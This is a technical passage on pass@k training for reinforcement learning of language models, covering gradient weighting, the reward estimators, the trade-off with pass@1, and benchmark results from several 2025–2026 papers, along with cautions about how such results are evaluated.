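On any single problem, training on pass@k pushes the parameters in the same direction as ordinary training, because ∇p is the gradient of pass@1. The strength of the push differs by a factor of k(1 − p)^(k−1), which the table gives for k = 8.

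| Success rate p | Factor for k = 8 | Chance that eight attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.46 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 3.83 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.4% |

Pass@8 training gives a problem with a success rate of p = 0.01 about 120 times the weight of one with p = 0.5. Compared with ordinary training, it gives more weight to problems with success rates below about 0.26 and less to the rest.

The factor doesn't help when every attempt fails and the model gets no signal, so small groups can still miss rare solutions.

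In practice, p is unknown, and the training program has only n attempts, of which c are correct. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of pass@k from these attempts. Each correct attempt gets a reward of k/n, and each wrong attempt gets k/n times the pass@(k − 1) estimated from the other n − 1 attempts. With 16 attempts, one success and k = 8, the correct attempt gets 0.5. Each wrong attempt gets 0.5 × 7/15, or about 0.23, because 7/15 of the groups of eight that contain a given wrong attempt also contain the success.

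The method doesn't have to reward wrong attempts. In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis used a less noisy version that rewards a correct attempt only for groups in which no other attempt is correct, and gives wrong attempts no reward. Both versions have the same gradient on average.

### Results on mathematics, code and puzzles

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B with 16 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they trained and tested on separate parts of MATH. For code, they trained on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and tested on HumanEval. Each table entry gives the score after training on pass@1, followed by the score after training on pass@8, both averaged over three runs.

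| Model and test | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2% → 20.7% | 37.1% → 42.6% | 42.6% → 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2% → 48.6% | 55.4% → 59.0% | 56.8% → 61.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, HumanEval | 37.7% → 35.8% | 55.1% → 65.6% | 61.0% → 71.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, HumanEval | 67.4% → 63.6% | 71.1% → 76.8% | 72.8% → 79.3% |

Training on pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4. In a further experiment, switching from pass@8 to pass@1 after 1,500 steps avoided the trade-off. The final model had a higher pass@k than the ordinary one at every tested k above 1, and its pass@1 was no lower.

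Walder and Karkhanis also report that a model scores best at the k it trained on, or the closest one available, but some of the scores behind this finding can't all come from the same attempts. After training on pass@4, Llama's HumanEval score rose by 0.3 points between k = 4 and k = 8 and by 2.7 points between k = 8 and k = 16. With fixed success rates, the second gain could be at most twice the first. Separate samples or different checkpoints for each k could explain the pattern.

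On an easy subset of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, pass@8 training raised pass@1 as well. Ordinary training stalled, and Gemma2-9B reached a pass@1 of only 2% and a pass@16 of 8% on held-out puzzles. With pass@8 training, it reached 27% and 45%. The share of training puzzles the model solved at least once, a measure of exploration during training, also rose from 12% to 84%.

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) divided the attempts at a problem into groups of k and gave every attempt the reward of the best one in its group. They then derived a formula that averages over all possible groups. With 32 attempts per problem, ordinary GRPO makes its largest total updates on problems that the model solves half the time. With their formula, the largest total updates are on problems that the model solves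 a quarter of the time for k = 4 and an eighth of the time for k = 8.

They tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, with two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models as base models.

| Training | 7B: pass@1 | 7B: pass@k | 32B: pass@1 | 32B: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| Pass@1 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
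| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k training beat ordinary training even on pass@1, and a second stage of ordinary training raised both pass@1 and pass@k further. Much of the final improvement came from cryptography puzzles, where the model's single-attempt success rate was 1% after ordinary training alone and 97% after both stages. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 96% on the same puzzles with ordinary training alone, and the two-stage procedure raised its overall pass@1 by only 1.6 points. As with ARC-AGI-1, the method helped most where ordinary training had stalled.

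### Why pass@1 can fall

Training on pass@k can lower pass@1 even when the two gradients point in the same direction on every problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conflict appears only after averaging over problems. All problems share the same parameters, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Pass@k training gives the hard problems more weight, which can reverse the direction of the average gradient.

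Suppose half of the problems have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.01. A small change to the parameters would raise p by 0.01 on each easy problem and lower it by 0.001 on each hard one. This change would raise pass@1 by 0.45 points but, with the factors for k = 8, lower pass@8 by about 0.34 points. Training on pass@8 would therefore make the opposite change and lower pass@1.

Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8, using 2,000 MATH problems in each of five runs. After 500 steps, pass@8 on 500 held-out problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when a small step along one gradient lowers the other score. The cosine fell from +0.03 at the start to −0.07 by step 125 and −0.25 at the end.

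In two larger distilled models, Barakat and colleagues found that the gradients of hard problems tended to oppose the overall pass@1 gradient. But they kept only problems that the models solved very often or hardly ever, which probably exaggerates the conflict. Pass@k training raised pass@1 on ARC-AGI-1 and in the smaller Enigmata model, so a conflict isn't inevitable. The effect of pass@k training on pass@1 depends on whether learning the hard problems improves or worsens performance on the others.

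### Problems the model never solves

In *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, Yu (2025) argues from the same gradient that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor objective. It gives no signal when every attempt fails, which is when exploration is most needed, and the factor in its gradient shrinks to zero on problems the model already solves reliably. As training concentrates probability on one solution, pass@k also approaches pass@1, so drawing k attempts adds little.

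The lack of signal from failed problems is a limit, but ordinary RLVR has it too. The shrinking factor is less of a fault, because it shifts training toward harder problems. Yu also says that pass@k offers no distinct training signal, since its gradient is parallel to that of pass@1. The two gradients are parallel on each problem, but the results of Barakat and colleagues show that they need not be when averaged over problems.

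Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested pass@k training on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts with a limit of 32k tokens. They trained the model on these problems using the reward formula of Walder and Karkhanis. Increasing k reduced both the number of problems the model solved within eight attempts and its average reward.

Their main explanation is that training can't amplify successes that don't occur. They add that rewarding wrong attempts narrows the gap in reward between right and wrong ones, which slows learning from the few successes. Whether the gap narrows depends on k. Their standard set-up drew eight attempts per problem. With one success among the eight, the formula gives a gap of 0.125 for k = 1 and 0.29 for k = 4, so the gap widens at first. At k = 8 it is zero, because every attempt gets the same reward, and GRPO then learns nothing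 from the success. Part of the harm at large k could therefore come from setting k too close to the number of attempts.

Showing the model the opening of a human-written solution during some of the training attempts worked better. Tested without these hints, the guided model solved 43% of the hard training problems within 16 attempts, compared with 33% after ordinary training on the same problems. The untrained model solved 7%, even though Qu and colleagues had chosen problems it had failed 128 times. Some of the problems were therefore solvable but very hard for the model, and ordinary training could still produce successes to reinforce.

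### A steeper curve from spread guesses

Chen, Qin and colleagues expect a model trained on pass@k to give varied answers when it is unsure. They found some evidence of this on maze puzzles, where the model's wrong answers became more varied under pass@k training but not under ordinary training. They interpret this variety as better exploration, but variety can also raise pass@k without the model's reasoning improving.

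Suppose a model has narrowed every problem on a test to two answers, A and B. A is correct on 60% of the problems and B on the other 40%, but the model can't distinguish the two groups. Its base version gives A in 90% of attempts. Always giving A maximizes pass@1, while giving A about 51% of the time maximizes pass@8.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 58% | 83% | 100% |
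| Trained on pass@1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained on pass@8 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Training on pass@8 produces the steepest curve up to k = 8, where the trained model scores 17 points above the base model, but the training adds no knowledge. The conflict between gradients is also extreme in this case, because any change that improves performance on the A problems worsens it on the B problems.

By k = 64, the lead over the base model has disappeared. Showing that pass@k training widened the search therefore requires testing at budgets far beyond the trained k and comparing the results with the base model's. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) ran part of such a test in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with k = 2, drew 1,024 test attempts per problem, and compared average scores on five mathematics benchmarks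 up to k = 256. GRPO was competitive at very small k, but their method overtook it as k grew. Their method also improved pass@256 over the method of Walder and Karkhanis, by 5.2% for Qwen and 2.4% for Llama. A lead that lasts to 128 times the trained k is harder to attribute to tuning for one budget. But these gains are over other training methods, and GRPO often loses coverage at large k, so beating it doesn't establish a gain over the base model.

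A rise in pass@1 would also be evidence against the model merely spreading its guesses, since spreading lowers pass@1 in the example. On KORBench, a reasoning benchmark outside the training tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model of Chen, Qin and colleagues improved from 36.5% to 47.7% on pass@1 and from 45.9% to 63.5% on pass@k. Ordinary training left both scores almost unchanged. Spreading guesses can't easily explain these gains, but more reliable formatting or better use of existing skills could.

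Testing on new problems matters more than usual after pass@k training, because this training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, and the model may memorize their answers without learning a method. The new problems should also have answers that are hard to guess. Otherwise, any gain from spreading guesses over many answers will carry over to them.

The weighting also makes lucky answers a bigger concern. If a model can only guess at a problem and is right once in 100 attempts, pass@8 training gives that problem about 120 times the weight of one it solves by sound reasoning half the time. CoT-Pass@K is therefore better evidence than pass@k alone for a model trained this way, particularly on problems it rarely solves.
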